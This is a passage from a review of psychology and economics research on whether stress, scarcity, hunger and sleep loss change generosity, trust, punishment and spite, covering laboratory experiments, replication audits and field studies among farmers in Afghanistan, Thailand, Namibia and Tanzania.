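How people interpret their own stress might also matter. Before the TSST-G, Oswald, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Reappraising stress-related arousal enhances prosocial behavior*, told 61 people to think of a racing heart as useful, while another 60 read something unrelated. These were the same 121 people who later played with the jurors. The advice had no general effect on prosocial behaviour. Those who found it effective did behave more prosocially, but people who readily accept an experimenter's advice may be more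 cooperative anyway, so the result isn't good evidence that reinterpreting stress makes anyone kinder.

### Do stressed people do whatever meets their needs?

Faber and Häusser (2021) offer an explanation that could cover many of these results. After reviewing research on acute stress and hunger, they argue that people in either state still respond flexibly, becoming more generous or more selfish depending on which is likely to meet the need that the stress or hunger has created.

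The account explains the results for friends well. Someone who has just embarrassed himself in front of a jury may want comfort, which friends can provide but charities can't. It also explains why stress didn't change how people treated political allies they had only just met. Oswald and colleagues use it to explain why participants were kinder to peers than to jurors. A peer might return the favour, and refusing to share with a juror might restore some lost pride.

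However, this result doesn't support the account much, because the account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. A person who craves approval after a humiliating speech might be especially generous to the jurors, since it was their approval that was missing.

Other findings fit less well. The Zurich men shared more with anonymous strangers who could neither comfort nor repay them, though they may have been trying to impress the experimenters. The stressed men in Forbes's experiment may have needed rest, but squeezing a handle to earn credits for themselves was no more restful than squeezing it for Thomas. In the shock experiment, people most obviously needed safety, and helping made them less safe. If threatened people mainly did what met that need, those whose brains tracked the danger most closely should have helped less, but they helped more.

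To test the account properly, researchers would have to say in advance what need a stressor creates, and then control whether helping can meet it. For example, they could have some participants face a disapproving jury and others hold a hand in ice water. Half of each group would expect to spend time with the recipient afterwards, and the other half would know they would never meet. If Faber and Häusser are right, expecting to meet the recipient should increase giving more after the jury than after the ice water, because company can relieve embarrassment better than it can relieve cold. None of the experiments described here varied both the need and whether helping could meet it. Hunger may be easier to study this way, because there is little doubt about what a hungry person needs.

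## Since 2012: scarcity, hunger and lost sleep in the laboratory

In 2012 the behavioural scientist Anuj Shah, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that shortages of food, money and time affect the mind in much the same way, by producing what became known as a scarcity mindset. Other researchers soon asked whether this mindset makes people less generous. Some reminded people of shortages or gave them small budgets in games, while others kept people from eating or sleeping.

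### The scarcity mindset

Someone with plenty of money buys groceries without much thought, while someone who is nearly broke has to plan the trip and keeps thinking about it afterwards. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir think this focus helps people waste less of whatever they are short of. But a person working out how to pay for this week's food may forget next month's rent or overlook the interest rate on a loan. Mullainathan and Shafir call this narrowing of attention "tunnelling". They also think that worrying about a shortage leaves people with less mental capacity for everything else.

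According to the theory, poor people take out expensive loans because of scarcity, not bad character. It predicts that anyone short of something will behave the same way, including a well-paid manager with too little time. But neither narrowed attention nor mental load has any obvious connection with kindness.

Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, suggest how this narrowed attention and mental load could affect the way people treat each other. People whose attention is fixed on what they lack would help others when helping could get it back, and act selfishly when selfishness could. Mental load makes it harder to deliberate, so people fall back on habit, and would be generous only if they have learned that generosity usually benefits them.

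Civai and colleagues describe a study from the COVID-19 lockdowns. People who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. They were also less willing to give up time outdoors to help end the lockdown sooner for everyone. People who mainly missed company cooperated more, perhaps because cooperation is a way of being with others. But nobody was assigned to miss either freedom or company, and people who miss company most may be more cooperative anyway.

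On this view, scarcity has no general effect on kindness. Like Faber and Häusser's similar account, the view can explain almost any result after the fact unless researchers establish beforehand what a person lacks and what their habits are.

### Angry Blueberries

The main evidence for tunnelling came from experiments that Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published in 2012. They randomly assigned players to be "rich" or "poor", with large or small budgets. In Angry Blueberries, a video game, players fired blueberries at targets. Rich players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, and poor players had 30, or 3 per level. The poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot. Some players could borrow shots from later levels at 100% interest. Among them, the poor borrowed a larger share of their budget than the rich did, and scored less than poor players who couldn't borrow.

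In another experiment, players who had few guesses in a word puzzle did worse on a later test of attention. The researchers thought that intense focus had tired the players, but another team failed to replicate the result. In 2019 Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five of their experiments online, with roughly 900 to 1,400 people in each, and reported the results in *An exercise in self-replication*. Nine of their 13 original analyses gave the same result, two gave a much weaker one and two did not replicate.

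The fatigue result was one of those that failed to replicate. Poor players originally averaged 45 correct answers and rich players 53, but in the replication poor players averaged 44 and rich players 42. The borrowing result replicated very well. In Angry Blueberries, poor players borrowed shots worth 20% of their budget, compared with 3% for rich players.

The borrowing is therefore real, but tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, explain it without any change in attention. The first shot on each level is the easiest because all the targets are still standing. Players earned 2.81 points on average with their first shot and 1.80 with their third, and rich players earned only 0.69 with their fifteenth. Poor players who couldn't borrow never fired the later, lower-scoring shots, so they averaged more points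 per shot. On the first three shots, the rich and the poor scored about equally well, even though the poor had aimed for longer.

The rules of the game can explain the borrowing too. Players could borrow only after they had used up their shots for a level. Poor players reached that point on 45% of levels and rich players on 2%. When they could borrow, poor players did so 69% of the time and rich players every time.

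Only 40% of the rich players had the chance to borrow, compared with 90% of the poor, and the rich players who did may have been unusual. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment that gave 174 rich and poor players the same number of chances to buy insurance against a later loss of points. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were not. The poor players bought 4.7 of the good policies on average, practically the same as the 4.9 the rich bought, though they should have bought fewer if scarcity makes people neglect the future. The poor were also less likely to buy the bad policies.

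This is a serious problem for tunnelling, the idea that focusing on a scarce resource makes people neglect other useful information. Tho Pesch and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that scarcity adds to mental load, but say that nobody else has shown that tunnelling happens. A small budget changes the choices people face, and this may be enough to change what they do.

Experiments on generosity can run into the same difficulty. In *When resources run short*, a 2026 study, people who had received less money were less willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly. The paper acknowledges that punishment may be relatively more expensive for someone with a small budget. Someone with €5 may give away less than someone with €50 simply because they have less to give, whether or not scarcity affects attention.

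### Reminders of scarcity

Experiments that only remind people of scarcity avoid the problem of unequal budgets, because everyone has the same money. Caroline Roux, Kelly Goldsmith and Andrea Bonezzi used this method in a series of experiments published in 2015. They expected thoughts of scarcity to make people competitive, and competitive people to do whatever benefits themselves.

In one experiment Roux describes, students recalled either times when they had lacked something or what they had done in the past week. They could then give a charity $1 of the $6 they had earned for taking part. Those who had thought about scarcity were more likely to keep the dollar, and they also scored higher on a questionnaire about competitiveness.

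In the other experiment, students imagined what they could not do if things such as water or petrol were unavailable. They then read a scenario in which an acquaintance had helped them with a difficult assignment, and said whether they would give the acquaintance a present. Thinking about scarcity made no difference when the present was just a thank-you. When the experimenters described the present as a way to get more help in future, students who had thought about scarcity were keener to give it and willing to spend more.

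Kellogg Insight's *It's Not About You. It's About Me* (2014) describes a similar effect on sharing with another person. Participants who had written about a situation where resources were scarce were more likely to allocate money to themselves than to an anonymous person. Goldsmith concludes that when times are hard, charities should emphasise what donors get out of giving.

These results suggest that reminders of scarcity make people more self-interested, even when they give more. A present that someone buys to get help with homework is closer to an investment than to kindness. The present was also imaginary, so it cost the students nothing. The evidence that competitiveness was responsible is weaker, because the students filled in the questionnaire measuring it after deciding about the dollar. Students who had just refused to give to charity might have described themselves as competitive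 to justify refusing.

### The replication audit

In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies to test how well such findings hold up. They started with 198 articles that cited the 2012 paper by Shah and colleagues, and looked for studies that included scarcity in their design and that they could repeat online. Two reviewers agreed on 23 suitable articles, and the team drew the final set at random. If an article contained several suitable studies, they chose one at random.

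The team used the original materials where they could, published their plans in advance, and recruited 2.5 times as many people as the original studies. Only four of the 20 replications gave a statistically significant result. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 80% of the replications, and it went in the opposite direction in 30%.

A year later, *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2022) changed some of these figures. The team acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had never been significant. They also withdrew one replication, which wasn't among the four successes, because its materials differed from the original ones, and ran it again. Shah and his co-authors had found mistakes in the analysis of two other replications, but correcting them hardly changed the results. In one case, the correlation rose from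 0.027 to 0.033.

Shah, Jiaying Zhao, Mullainathan and Shafir still objected to the audit in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). Their own replications had been much more successful, but these repeated games in which players really did have fewer shots or less time. O'Donnell and colleagues repeated a wide range of studies by people who had cited Shah's group, many of which relied on reminders or imagined shortages. The audit is therefore better evidence about scarcity research in general than about the original games.

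None of the four successful replications was about helping. They found that economic insecurity makes people report being in more physical pain, that imagining a loss of income makes them think less far ahead, and that financial constraints affect borrowing and what people like to buy. O'Donnell and colleagues advise researchers to build on the link between money worries and financial decisions but be wary of the rest.

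The audit did include one study from the 2015 paper by Roux, Goldsmith and Bonezzi. According to FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, the scarcity manipulation had no overall effect (p = 0.90). People's social value orientation, or how much weight they give to others' interests compared with their own, did predict the outcome. The replication had a little over 400 participants. If they were split evenly between two groups, it would have detected an SMD of 0.3 about 85% of the time. The catalogue nevertheless lists the result as "mixed".

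FORRT lists 16 other studies from the audit, and none of them is about helping. Two come fairly close, one on whether parents spend more on daughters or sons in a recession and the other on whether limited special offers make shoppers aggressive. The audit therefore provides very little direct evidence about generosity, but its results make it harder to trust a single experiment in which thinking about scarcity for a few minutes changes how people treat others.

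### Following the crowd

Newer experiments have also found that scarcity can increase cooperation. In the first of three experiments in *Scarcity and Cooperation* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), 60 students in China estimated how many dots were on a screen. Half had about one token throughout, and the others had about ten. Everyone needed at least one token at the end of each block to earn a 5-yuan bonus, so the first group was always close to losing it.

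Between these tasks, the students played a public goods game with separate money. Each of four players had 8 yuan and could either keep it or pay it into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each contribution therefore lost the contributor 4 yuan and gained the other three players 4 yuan each. About 70% of the other players contributed in one block and about 30% in the other.

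When most of the others contributed, students with few tokens contributed 58% of the time and students with many tokens 39% of the time. When few of the others contributed, the two groups contributed 23% and 22% of the time. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let students choose how much to contribute and when they used group incentives to signal that cooperation was expected.

Luo and colleagues conclude that scarcity makes people more responsive to strong norms of cooperation. The students in both groups were equally good at judging how many others had contributed, so they differed in how far they followed the majority. But people can follow the majority without caring about it, and the students with few tokens were also less confident, which may have made them copy others more. They were also much more stressed, with an SMD of about 1, so the experiment can't separate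 the effects of scarcity and stress. The samples were small too, with 54 and 70 students in the other two experiments.

Scarcity may also change whom people help. Civai and colleagues cite research in which people who felt short of money favoured local charities over international ones. In other experiments, white Americans under scarcity processed dark faces differently, and those who showed a larger difference shared less with Black people. These findings fit the idea that scarcity makes people favour their own group, though Civai and colleagues also describe farming communities where the opposite happened.

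### Cheating and other people's pain

People who are short of something might also cheat to get it. *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbaek, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 published and unpublished studies with 6,921 participants and separated four kinds of scarcity. A positive SMD in the table means that people with less behaved more dishonestly.

| Kind of scarcity | SMD |
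|---|---|
| Hunger, thirst and other bodily need | 0.39 |
| Reminders of scarcity | 0.32 |
| Having less money, often within an experiment | 0.24 |
| Low social class | 0.02 |

Temporary shortages increased dishonesty, but lifelong disadvantage did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty has a lasting effect on people's morals. It also suggests that researchers shouldn't assume every kind of scarcity produces the same mindset.

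Elbaek and colleagues report that their results were robust to publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking findings over dull ones. The audit still gives some reason to doubt the figure for reminders in particular, but it didn't concentrate on cheating, so it doesn't directly contradict their results.

Dishonesty is also an uncertain measure of caring. In many of these experiments, people could lie about a score to win money, and the lie had no particular victim. Elbaek and colleagues describe research by Francesca Gino and Lamar Pierce in which unequal pay led some people to lie to help a worse-off partner, although people who had received less than their partner also cheated more, partly out of envy.

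Studies of hunger and thirst suggest that deprived people become more willing to cheat for what they lack, but not generally unscrupulous. Yam and colleagues found in five experiments in 2014 that hungry or thirsty people were more willing to behave unethically to get food or drink, but less willing to do so for unrelated things. Williams and colleagues found in 2016 that deprived people cheated more for a prize only if it would relieve their hunger or thirst.

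Scarcity may also affect empathy itself. Civai and colleagues report an experiment in which scarcity lowered people's ratings of how much pain others were in. They think this could be one way scarcity reduces helping, which is plausible. But someone who rates another person's pain as mild may be misjudging it rather than failing to share it, so the result could concern cognitive as much as affective empathy. To show that lower ratings lead to less help, researchers would also have to change the ratings and see whether helping changes too.

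Other research in the same review suggests that cognitive empathy helps people stay generous under scarcity. People who described themselves as good at understanding others were more willing to share under scarcity than people who didn't. This is again a correlation, since the experimenters didn't control the trait.

### Hunger

Reminding people of scarcity changes what they think about for a few minutes, but not what they have. A student who recalls a month without money can still buy lunch afterwards. If the reminder has no effect, it is hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or the reminder was too weak. If it does have an effect, that may be because it hinted at what the experimenters wanted to see.

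Hunger is a better test because the need is real, whatever the person is thinking about. Experimenters can decide at random who eats and measure blood sugar to check that the procedure worked. Hungry participants also have as much money to divide with a stranger as fed ones do, so a smaller budget can't explain a smaller gift.

Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen used this method in 2013. Danish students who had gone several hours without food drank either a sugary soft drink or an artificially sweetened one. Both drinks were sweet, so the students had little reason to guess what the difference was for. Those whose blood sugar stayed low expressed more support for social welfare than those who had drunk sugar.

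Aarøe and Petersen then had the students play a dictator game for real money. Students with low blood sugar were no more generous than the others, so the researchers think these students' support for welfare was "cheap talk". Their evolutionary explanation is that a hungry person gains by encouraging everyone else to share, and that people still respond this way when the sharing happens through taxes and benefits. Someone who saw only the questionnaire answers could have concluded that hunger makes people more caring.

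Low blood sugar changed what the students said they supported but had no detectable effect on what they gave. The evolutionary account is one possible explanation. Another is that hunger makes people sympathise with those in need without making them more willing to give their own money.

Jan Häusser, Nadira Faber and colleagues tested actual generosity more thoroughly in 2019, with 795 people in four studies. They used dictator games and public goods games, where the outcome depends on what others do. Some decisions were about money and others about food. Participants in the hungry group felt hungrier and had lower blood sugar, as intended, but hunger had no significant effect on prosocial behaviour in any of the individual studies.

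When the researchers combined all the tasks, they found a very small effect of about 0.1 standard deviations in games like the dictator game, and no significant effect in games like the public goods game. With 795 people divided evenly into two groups, the margin of error would be roughly 0.14 standard deviations either way. Hunger might still matter a little, but a large general effect is unlikely.

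In a fifth study, nearly 200 people predicted what hunger would do, and they strongly expected it to make people less prosocial. This is probably because hunger can make people short-tempered, but a bad mood doesn't have to make someone less willing to share.

Hungry people did not share less food, which fits poorly with the needs account that Faber and Häusser themselves proposed two years later. If people mainly do whatever meets their needs, hungry people should have kept more food to relieve their hunger. The result also contrasts with the experiments in which hungry people cheated to get food. Perhaps people are more willing to break a rule to get food than to refuse to share it with another person, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

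The volunteers had missed a meal or two and knew they could soon eat. They were much better off than the men in the Minnesota starvation study, let alone the Ik during a famine. Hunger may therefore affect generosity only when it is more severe or when people don't know where their next meal will come from. Ethics committees would not allow an experiment to test this, so the evidence has to come from outside the laboratory.

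### Lost sleep

Sleep is a useful comparison with food and money because people can't give it away. A tired person who refuses to lend a pen doesn't get any sleep back. So if tired people help less, they are probably not doing it to conserve sleep.

In 2022 Eti Ben Simon, Matthew Walker and colleagues reported three studies of sleep and helping. In the first, 24 people came to the laboratory twice, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. Each time they answered questions about whether they would help in everyday situations, and they were less willing to after the sleepless night. In a brain scanner, they also showed less activity in regions people use when thinking about what is on someone else's mind.

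Because each person took part in both conditions, differences in personality can't explain the result. But the participants knew whether they had slept, and most people could guess how a sleepless night is supposed to affect them. They also only said what they would do, which is a reason for caution, since generous words in the hunger experiment weren't matched by generous actions. Here, though, the answers were less generous and so less flattering to the participants.

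The second study followed more than 100 people over several nights at home. They were less willing to help after sleeping worse than usual, and how well they slept mattered more than how long. The pattern therefore appears in everyday life as well as after a night without sleep in a laboratory, but the study can't show what caused it. A quarrel or a worry about work could spoil someone's sleep and also make them less helpful the next day.

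In the third study, Ben Simon and colleagues examined more than 3 million actual donations made between 2001 and 2016 through DonorsChoose, a website where people pay for classroom supplies. Most of the United States moves its clocks forward an hour each spring, so many people lose some sleep. Donations fell by about 10% in the week after the change. They didn't fall in states that don't change their clocks, and there was no similar drop in autumn, when people gain an hour.

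The comparison with other states makes it less likely that a coincidence, such as a school holiday or a tax deadline, explains the result. The donors also did not know that anyone was studying their sleep, and they were giving real money to people who needed it.

However, nobody measured how much the donors slept, and the clock change also makes evenings lighter, so people may have been outdoors instead of at their computers. If that were the whole explanation, donations should rise when evenings become darker in autumn, but the researchers found no such change. Tiredness is therefore a reasonable explanation for the drop.

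The drop in donations after the clock change may not mean that tired people care less. Donors have to find a project, choose an amount and enter a card number, and tired people may put off all kinds of optional tasks. To test this, researchers could compare donations with online purchases that take about as many clicks. If both fell by 10%, the clock change would have made people less active in general rather than less kind.

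## Since 2014: scarcity outside the laboratory

Many subsistence farmers run short of food or money every year in the months before the harvest. Economists have run the dictator game and similar games in these farmers' villages to study shortages more serious than a missed meal. In Afghanistan and Thailand, farmers gave away about as much in the lean season as after the harvest. Shortage seems to have more effect on whether people trust, punish or harm each other.

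### Lean months and dry land

The usual method is to have the same kind of people play the same game during a shortage and again when it is over. Farmers can't choose when their rice ripens, so generous and selfish farmers run short at the same time, and a difference in how they play between seasons is unlikely to come from their characters. Researchers can use the days before and after payday in the same way. Comparisons between richer and poorer people lack this advantage. They also show little difference on average. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 471 studies in which the correlation between social class and prosocial behaviour was only 0.065.

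However, other things besides a farmer's income change with the seasons. In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš questioned the same 207 Afghan farmers in April 2013, when food was short, and again in October, after the harvest.

| | Lean season | After the harvest |
|---|---|---|
| In debt | 86% | 70% |
| Times they ate meat in the past week | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Days they were unable to work in the past month | 7.9 | 2.3 |
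| Reported unusually high levels of human disease | 50% | 20% |
| Stress score, from 0 to 8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Took part in a dispute in the past month | 14% | 8% |

The lean season was also a time of illness and stress, so these comparisons can't isolate scarcity as well as an experiment that withholds a sugary drink. Weather may matter too. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of experiments on destructive behaviour, describes research in which extreme heat made people more likely to destroy each other's money. In addition, 84 of the 291 men who played in April were missing in October, most of them because they had gone elsewhere to work.

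Researchers can avoid seasonal effects by comparing a dry area with a greener one at the same time of year. But the two areas have different people, and any other difference between the places could explain the result.

### Spite in southern Namibia

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, compared two such areas. They recruited 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia, 60 from land that produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and 60 from land that produces less than 100. This difference comes mainly from the soil. All the herders belonged to the Nama ethnic group, spoke the same language and were Christians. Newcomers need permission to settle, so it is unlikely that unpleasant people had moved to the poorer land.

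The herders played the joy-of-destruction game. Two anonymous players each received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. Each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. They decided at the same time and played only once, so destroying money earned a player nothing and couldn't change how the other player behaved.

On the poorer land, 24 of the 60 herders (40%) destroyed their partner's money, compared with 14 of the 60 (23%) on the richer land. That is about 1.7 times as many, which the paper rounds up to "twice as often". The gap of 17 percentage points has a rough 95% interval from just above zero to 33 points. It remained after the researchers controlled for how many animals each herder owned, so it probably reflects more than individual poverty. The published version, *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), links the spite to long exposure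 to scarcity.

Some players may have acted out of fear of the other player. Jeon and Mago describe two experiments in which almost nobody destroyed anything when only one player could, though in two others between 11% and 16% did. Prediger and colleagues asked the herders what they expected their partner to do, and the numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the herder expected | Poorer land: destroyed money | Richer land: destroyed money |
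|---|---|---|
| Partner would destroy my money | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Partner would not | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |

Herders on the poorer land were no more likely to expect an attack, but they were more likely to destroy money whether or not they expected one. The 10 who destroyed money without expecting an attack are the best evidence of spite. But the researchers asked about expectations after the decision, so a few herders may have claimed to be afraid to excuse what they had done.

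The same herders also played a public goods game in groups of three. Those on the poorer land contributed 47% of their money on average and those on the richer land 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but turn spiteful when nobody can gain and they risk falling behind others. If so, scarcity made these herders more sensitive to their rank without making them less willing to cooperate.

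The evidence that scarcity was responsible is still fairly thin, because it comes from only two areas. A study of Syrian refugees offers some support. Jeon and Mago report that in 2020 Saleh found more destruction in refugee camp districts with fewer facilities. The refugees were also harsher towards people from other districts than towards people from their own.

### Neighbours and outsiders in Thailand and Guatemala

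Boonmanunt and Meier (2020), in *The Effect of Financial Constraints on In-Group Bias*, tested whether scarcity makes people favour their own group, as the refugees did. They studied 568 rice farmers from 48 villages in north-eastern Thailand, visiting 24 randomly chosen villages in September 2017, before the harvest, and the other 24 in December, after it. Average monthly household income was nearly four times as high after the harvest, and 95% of farmers had some savings, compared with 76% before.

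Half the farmers played with someone from their own village and half with someone from another village. In one game, each player had 40 baht and could keep it or pass it to the other player, and the experimenters doubled any money passed. If both players passed their money, they got 80 baht each, but each could always earn 40 baht more by keeping it. In a second game, other farmers could pay to punish a player who had kept the money. The third was a dictator game with 100 baht.

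| | Partner from own village | Partner from another village |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the money on, before harvest | 47% | 39% |
| Passed the money on, after harvest | 52% | 38% |
| Punishment for keeping it, before harvest | 3.7 baht | 4.4 baht |
| Punishment for keeping it, after harvest | 3.0 baht | 5.3 baht |
| Gift in the dictator game, before harvest | 37.3 baht | 33.1 baht |
| Gift in the dictator game, after harvest | 36.8 baht | 32.5 baht |

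Farmers favoured their own village in the dictator game by about 4 baht in both seasons. In the other two games, they significantly favoured it only after the harvest. In 2020 Boonmanunt and Meier concluded that favouritism in these games existed only when people had more money.

That conclusion is too strong. A significant gap after the harvest and a non-significant one before it don't show that the gap changed. Favouritism in passing money on rose from 8 to 14 percentage points, but the 6-point rise has a rough 95% interval from −10 to 22, and the researchers' own test found no significant change. They were more cautious in the version published in 2023, saying that financial constraints did not increase favouritism and hedging the claim that it appeared after the harvest with "seem to suggest". The experiment is reasonable evidence that shortage doesn't make villagers turn sharply on outsiders,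 but weak evidence that it makes them fairer.

Aksoy and Palma (2019) found a similar pattern in Guatemala. In *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, they tested coffee farmers in a small, isolated village before and during the harvest. Palma calls the village "a kind of petri dish" in Word&Way's *It's Not for the Money. Scammers Cheat Because They're Cheaters*, because the same people go through seven lean months and five good ones every year. According to Boonmanunt and Meier, these farmers favoured their own group during the harvest, both when they shared money and when they cheated, but not in the lean months. Finding the pattern in two very different countries makes it more convincing, though the Guatemalan study covers a single village.

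Neither group of farmers cheated more for themselves when they were poor. AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019) quotes Aksoy as saying that scarcity had no significant effect on cheating for personal gain in Guatemala. Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier found the same with the 568 Thai farmers. In the meta-analysis by Elbaek and colleagues, by contrast, temporary shortages increased dishonesty. Perhaps a shortage that comes every year is less disturbing than an unexpected one created by an experimenter.

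The Thai farmers also responded less to social norms when they were poor. A reminder of the norm reduced cheating after the harvest but not before it. Luo and colleagues found roughly the opposite among Chinese students, who followed a cooperative majority more closely when they had few tokens. Being told about a norm may be less persuasive than seeing most people follow it.

### Less punishment in Afghanistan

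The Afghan study is in some ways the strongest, because Bartoš followed the same men over time instead of comparing different people. They came from ten villages in Balkh province, one of the poorest parts of the country, and played anonymously with others from their own village. The first player divided 10 units between himself and a second player, who had nothing. In one version of the game, a third player with 5 units could pay 1 unit to take 3 from the first player, or 2 units to take 6. The third player decided in advance how he would respond to every possible division.

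After the harvest, 94% of these third players were prepared to punish someone who kept everything, compared with only 62% in the lean season. The smallest gift they would leave unpunished fell from an average of 3.0 units to 1.4. When Bartoš matched the players' choices at random many times, about 40% of the first players would have been punished after the harvest and 18% in the lean season.

Giving hardly changed. When nobody could punish them, the men gave an average of 3.2 units after the harvest and 3.0 in the lean season. Adjusted for age, schooling and village, giving was about 0.2 units lower in the lean season, with a rough 95% interval from a drop of 0.6 to a rise of 0.3. A large drop in generosity is therefore very unlikely.

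Bartoš also considered several other explanations. The lean season always came first, so the men might have punished more in October because they had played before. But newcomers who played only once behaved similarly. Raising the stakes by half to match lean-season prices made no real difference. The drop in punishment was related to how badly the season had hit a man's village, not how badly it had hit him, so he probably wasn't just saving money. Bartoš thinks the village's norms had changed.

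It is hard to say whether less punishment means less caring. Someone who lets a selfish neighbour off may sympathise with a person who has little to spare, or may no longer mind that the other neighbour got nothing. Bartoš's view seems to have shifted. Bartoš argued against leniency as the reason in an earlier version (Bartoš 2018) and saw limited evidence that grievances were holding people back, but wrote in the later version that leniency may protect people who have too little to share. In the game, though, every first player had just received 10 units and could afford to share in either season, so if the third players were being lenient, they were applying a rule from everyday life to a situation it didn't fit.

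The first players didn't seem to notice the change. About 70% of them expected to escape punishment in both seasons. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would go on sharing once they realized that nobody would punish them for keeping everything.

### Trust when food runs out in Tanzania

The Thai farmers were short of money, but many had savings. Agneman, Falco and colleagues (2023), in *The Material Basis of Cooperation*, wanted to study people who were short of food, so they worked in rural Tanzania, where many farmers have no savings and eat less before the harvest. Their 2022 conference poster, *The Material Basis for Cooperation*, opens with a remark from earlier research in the region: "You cannot trust anyone with food when it is the time of hunger."

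The farmers played an investment game like the trust game. They trusted less in the lean season, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. According to the project summary *Does Scarcity Reduce Cooperation*, the farmers made fewer investments that were good for both players together but risky for the investor.

This harms a village, because partners who don't trust each other miss chances to become better off. But, as in the laboratory, less trust doesn't necessarily mean less caring. Losing a stake is a bad investment for someone with a full grain store, but it may leave someone with an empty one without dinner. The researchers chose the game partly because trusting can be profitable, so they were not trying to measure pure kindness.

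The risk may also explain why scarcity affected trust in Tanzania but not gifts in Afghanistan, since a man who gives away 3 of his 10 units knows exactly what he will lose.

### Misdelivered envelopes

In a field experiment in a Dutch city, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tried to find out whether rich people are more selfish than poor people or just have more money. They put envelopes addressed to someone else through the letterboxes of rich and poor homes, as if misdelivered, and counted how many came back. The residents didn't know they were in an experiment. The economists published the study in 2021, after circulating it as a working paper in 2017.

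Rich households returned more of the envelopes, which could mean that they were kinder or that they had less use for the money. To separate these explanations, the economists varied what people could see inside. Some envelopes held cash, and others held a bank transfer card that only the addressee could use. Keeping a card saved a household a trip to the postbox but gained it nothing else, so the return rate for cards measured how willing people were to take trouble for a stranger when money didn't tempt them. How far the return rate fell when the envelopes held cash instead measured how much the money tempted them.

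Besides facing this temptation, people in poor households may put off a small errand because they are worried about bills, even if they would be glad to help. When the economists accounted for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of money to the poor, they found no remaining difference in unselfishness. Boonmanunt and Meier cite the study as evidence that poverty doesn't affect social preferences.

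The raw result is more secure than this interpretation, because the economists controlled what was in the envelopes but couldn't randomly make households rich or poor. They needed a statistical model to estimate how people would have behaved without money worries. Even if people in poor homes are just as kind, a stranger waiting for a lost €20 note is still worse off when it lands in one.

### When sharing works as insurance

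The games above hide the players' identities so that nobody can expect a favour in return. In real villages, people usually know whom they are helping, so giving can work as insurance, as Evans-Pritchard described among the Nuer. Economists call this informal risk sharing, and it matters most where farmers have no bank or insurance company and where grain doesn't keep. More than 90% of the Afghan farmers stored their produce at home or in holes in the ground.

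Suppose that every year chance gives one of two households a harvest of 8 sacks of grain and the other a harvest of 2, and neither can store any for the following year. A sack means more to a hungry family than to a well-fed one, so let 2 sacks be worth 0 points of well-being, 5 sacks 10 points and 8 sacks 13 points. If the households never share, each gets 13 points in half the years and 0 in the rest, or 6.5 on average. If the lucky household always gives 3 sacks to the other, both have 5 sacks and 10 points every year.

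The lucky household loses 3 points now by giving, but the arrangement is worth an average of 3.5 points in each future year that it lasts. If d is the chance that the arrangement survives from one year to the next, its expected future value is 3.5 × d / (1 − d), which exceeds 3 when d is above about 46%. So even a completely selfish household should give if the two are reasonably likely to stay neighbours and its neighbour would never help again after a refusal.

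Now suppose that drought always hits both households at once. In a drought each has 2 sacks, and their combined 4 are fewer than the 5 that one household needs. When the rains are good, both have 8 sacks and neither needs help. An agreement to share would therefore never help either household. The table shows the cases in between, where the households' fortunes differ in some years and match in others.

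| Years in which only one household has a bad harvest | Average yearly gain from sharing | Chance of survival needed for a selfish household to give |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 points | 46% |
| Half | 1.75 points | 63% |
| One in ten | 0.35 points | 90% |
| None | 0 points | Never worthwhile |

The same households, with the same character and average harvest, would be generous in the first row and keep everything in the last row. The Maasai's experience of drought and epidemics fits this pattern, and the Ik's famine may too. Bartoš notes that a common Bengali word for famine means "alms are scarce".

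Most lean seasons lie between the extremes. Everyone in an Afghan village runs short in April, but only some fall ill or lose animals, so neighbours can still insure each other against part of the danger. But Bartoš (2016) points out that people need this insurance most when it is hardest to provide.

The households in this example could help each other without caring about each other. Concern would make them more willing to give, and it is the only reason left to give when everyone is short at once. The steady gifts in the Afghan and Thai dictator games may reflect concern, because an anonymous partner can't repay anyone. Insurance could still explain them if years of helping neighbours had turned into a habit, and the games can't separate such a habit from real concern.

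### Explaining results that go both ways

Civai and colleagues have tried to explain many of these findings with an account of scarcity in which people help when helping can restore what they lack. Personality, social norms and the kind of society people live in also affect whether they help.

In *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, Civai, Caserotti and colleagues found that people who missed company cooperated more, while people who missed freedom cooperated less. The study also considered material shortages, such as lost jobs and poorer access to healthcare. The preprint, *Perceived scarcity and cooperation contextualized to the COVID-19 pandemic*, describes two public goods games, one in which participants contributed money and another in which they contributed hours spent indoors to shorten the lockdown.

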